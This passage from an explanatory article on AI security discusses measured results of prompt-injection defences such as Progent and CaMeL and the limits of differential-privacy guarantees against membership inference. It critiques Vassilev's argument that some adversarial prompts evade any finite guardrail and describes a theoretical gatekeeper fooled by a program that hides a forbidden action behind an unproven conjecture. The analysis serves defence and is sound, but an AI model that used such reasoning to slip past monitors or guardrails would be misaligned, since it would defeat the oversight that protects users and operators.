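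Other tests of system-level defences gave conflicting results. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permissions, with a small open-weight model. Progent cut attack success from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and the only kind of adaptive attack they tried did no better. But the share of tasks completed fell from 45 to 27 per cent. In *INFUSE* (2026), a simplified version of CaMeL hardly changed attack success, while Progent reduced usefulness by 64 to 75 per cent on three of four models. The only added defence that clearly improved security in that test was a specially trained model. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke used a design like CaMeL's, so it is unclear how well such designs would survive an equally determined attack.

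### How narrow a formal guarantee can be

Differential privacy provides a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on the attacker's method. A training method has this guarantee if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

In membership inference, the attacker's true positive rate (TPR) is the chance that he says a record was in the training data when it was, and his false positive rate (FPR) is the chance that he says so when it wasn't. The two cases differ by only one record, so

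TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

If δ is 0, the false positive rate is 1 per cent and ε is 1, the attacker can correctly identify at most 2.7 per cent of members. If ε is 8, the formula gives 2,981 per cent, which sets no limit because no rate can exceed 100 per cent. At this false positive rate, the formula stops being useful once ε reaches about 4.6. A model trained with a larger ε may still resist membership inference in practice, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

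The guarantee also covers only one record at a time. If a patient has five records in the training data, the factor becomes e^(5ε). With ε at 1 and the same false positive rate, the cap rises from 2.7 to 148 per cent, and a cap above 100 per cent gives the patient no protection. To protect patients, a hospital would have to treat all of each patient's records as a single unit.

Even a strong guarantee protects only training records. It wouldn't stop a competitor from copying the model through queries, or protect documents that a chatbot retrieves after training. NIST puts all these losses under privacy, so a company that reads "privacy guarantee" on a product still has to ask what the guarantee covers.

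### Can a finite set of guardrails resist every prompt?

Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that it can't. His argument, published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a consistent and sufficiently powerful set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement.

Vassilev first imagines a system that accepts prompts of any length. He treats its guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of that statement. The policy has to block infinitely many prompts, because an attacker can always lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless text.

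For any number *n*, the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits" is true for infinitely many blocked prompts, because only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer and each outputs at most one prompt.

A program could search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker verifies the statement. If *n* is a million, writing it down takes about 20 bits, so if the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the total is about 10,020. But if the program ever output a prompt, those 10,020 bits would have produced something that supposedly needs more than a million bits. The checker therefore can't verify the statement for any prompt, even though it is true for infinitely many.

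From this, Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The proof doesn't spell out that step, and I don't think it follows. The checker can't verify a statement about how briefly a program can describe a prompt, but a guardrail can block the prompt without verifying it. The policy also already blocks the prompts in the proof. A guardrail that refused everything would resist every attack, so a valid theorem would also have to require the system to answer acceptable requests.

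Vassilev gives a second version of his proof for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. With that limit, a complete list of prompts and correct decisions could exist in principle. He is right that nobody could compile or test such a list, but that is a practical argument and doesn't rely on Gödel's work. The experiments by Nasr and colleagues are better evidence for his conclusion than the proof.

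Even if the conclusion is correct, it doesn't show how to find a successful prompt, how long a search would take or how much damage the prompt would do. The damage depends partly on what the system can do, so a chatbot with no way to send email can't be prompted to send any. Vassilev goes further than the conclusion in a NIST announcement, saying that some prompt could potentially defeat "any defensive infrastructure" around an AI system.

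The proof seems to have received mostly press coverage and little published criticism. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves a related result about a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. One example is a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, which remains unproven, is true. A gatekeeper could watch the program for years without learning whether it will ever perform the forbidden action.

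Here the gatekeeper can't prove a statement about safety itself, so the argument doesn't have the gap in Vassilev's. Pérez-Acle also claims less, saying that his theorem covers the worst case and doesn't show that real agents fail. A gatekeeper can still refuse any program that it can't show to be safe, as long as it admits the ones it must. Like CaMeL, it would give up some useful work in return for security.

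Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on his proof. He recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. He hopes to make new attacks too expensive for most attackers, which is a more realistic aim than making them impossible.

### Does other NIST guidance use the four goals?

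In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, its three focus areas are securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI, and each follows the framework's six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover). The draft's main structure doesn't follow the four attacker goals.

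The summary says companies should include adversarial input, model evasion and data poisoning in their risk assessments. These are closer to techniques than to goals. The summary doesn't mention the four goals, though the draft's detailed tables may.

NIST is also developing control overlays, which adapt its catalogue of security controls to AI systems and give more detailed instructions than the profile. It is unclear whether the overlays will use the four goals.

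A company could combine the two schemes itself by applying each function to each goal. For privacy, "protect" might mean restricting which files the assistant can read, "detect" might mean an alert when it contacts a new address, and "respond" might mean revoking its access to the mailbox. For availability, they might mean a token budget, an alert when one request uses far more computation than usual, and a way to stop that request without interrupting other users.
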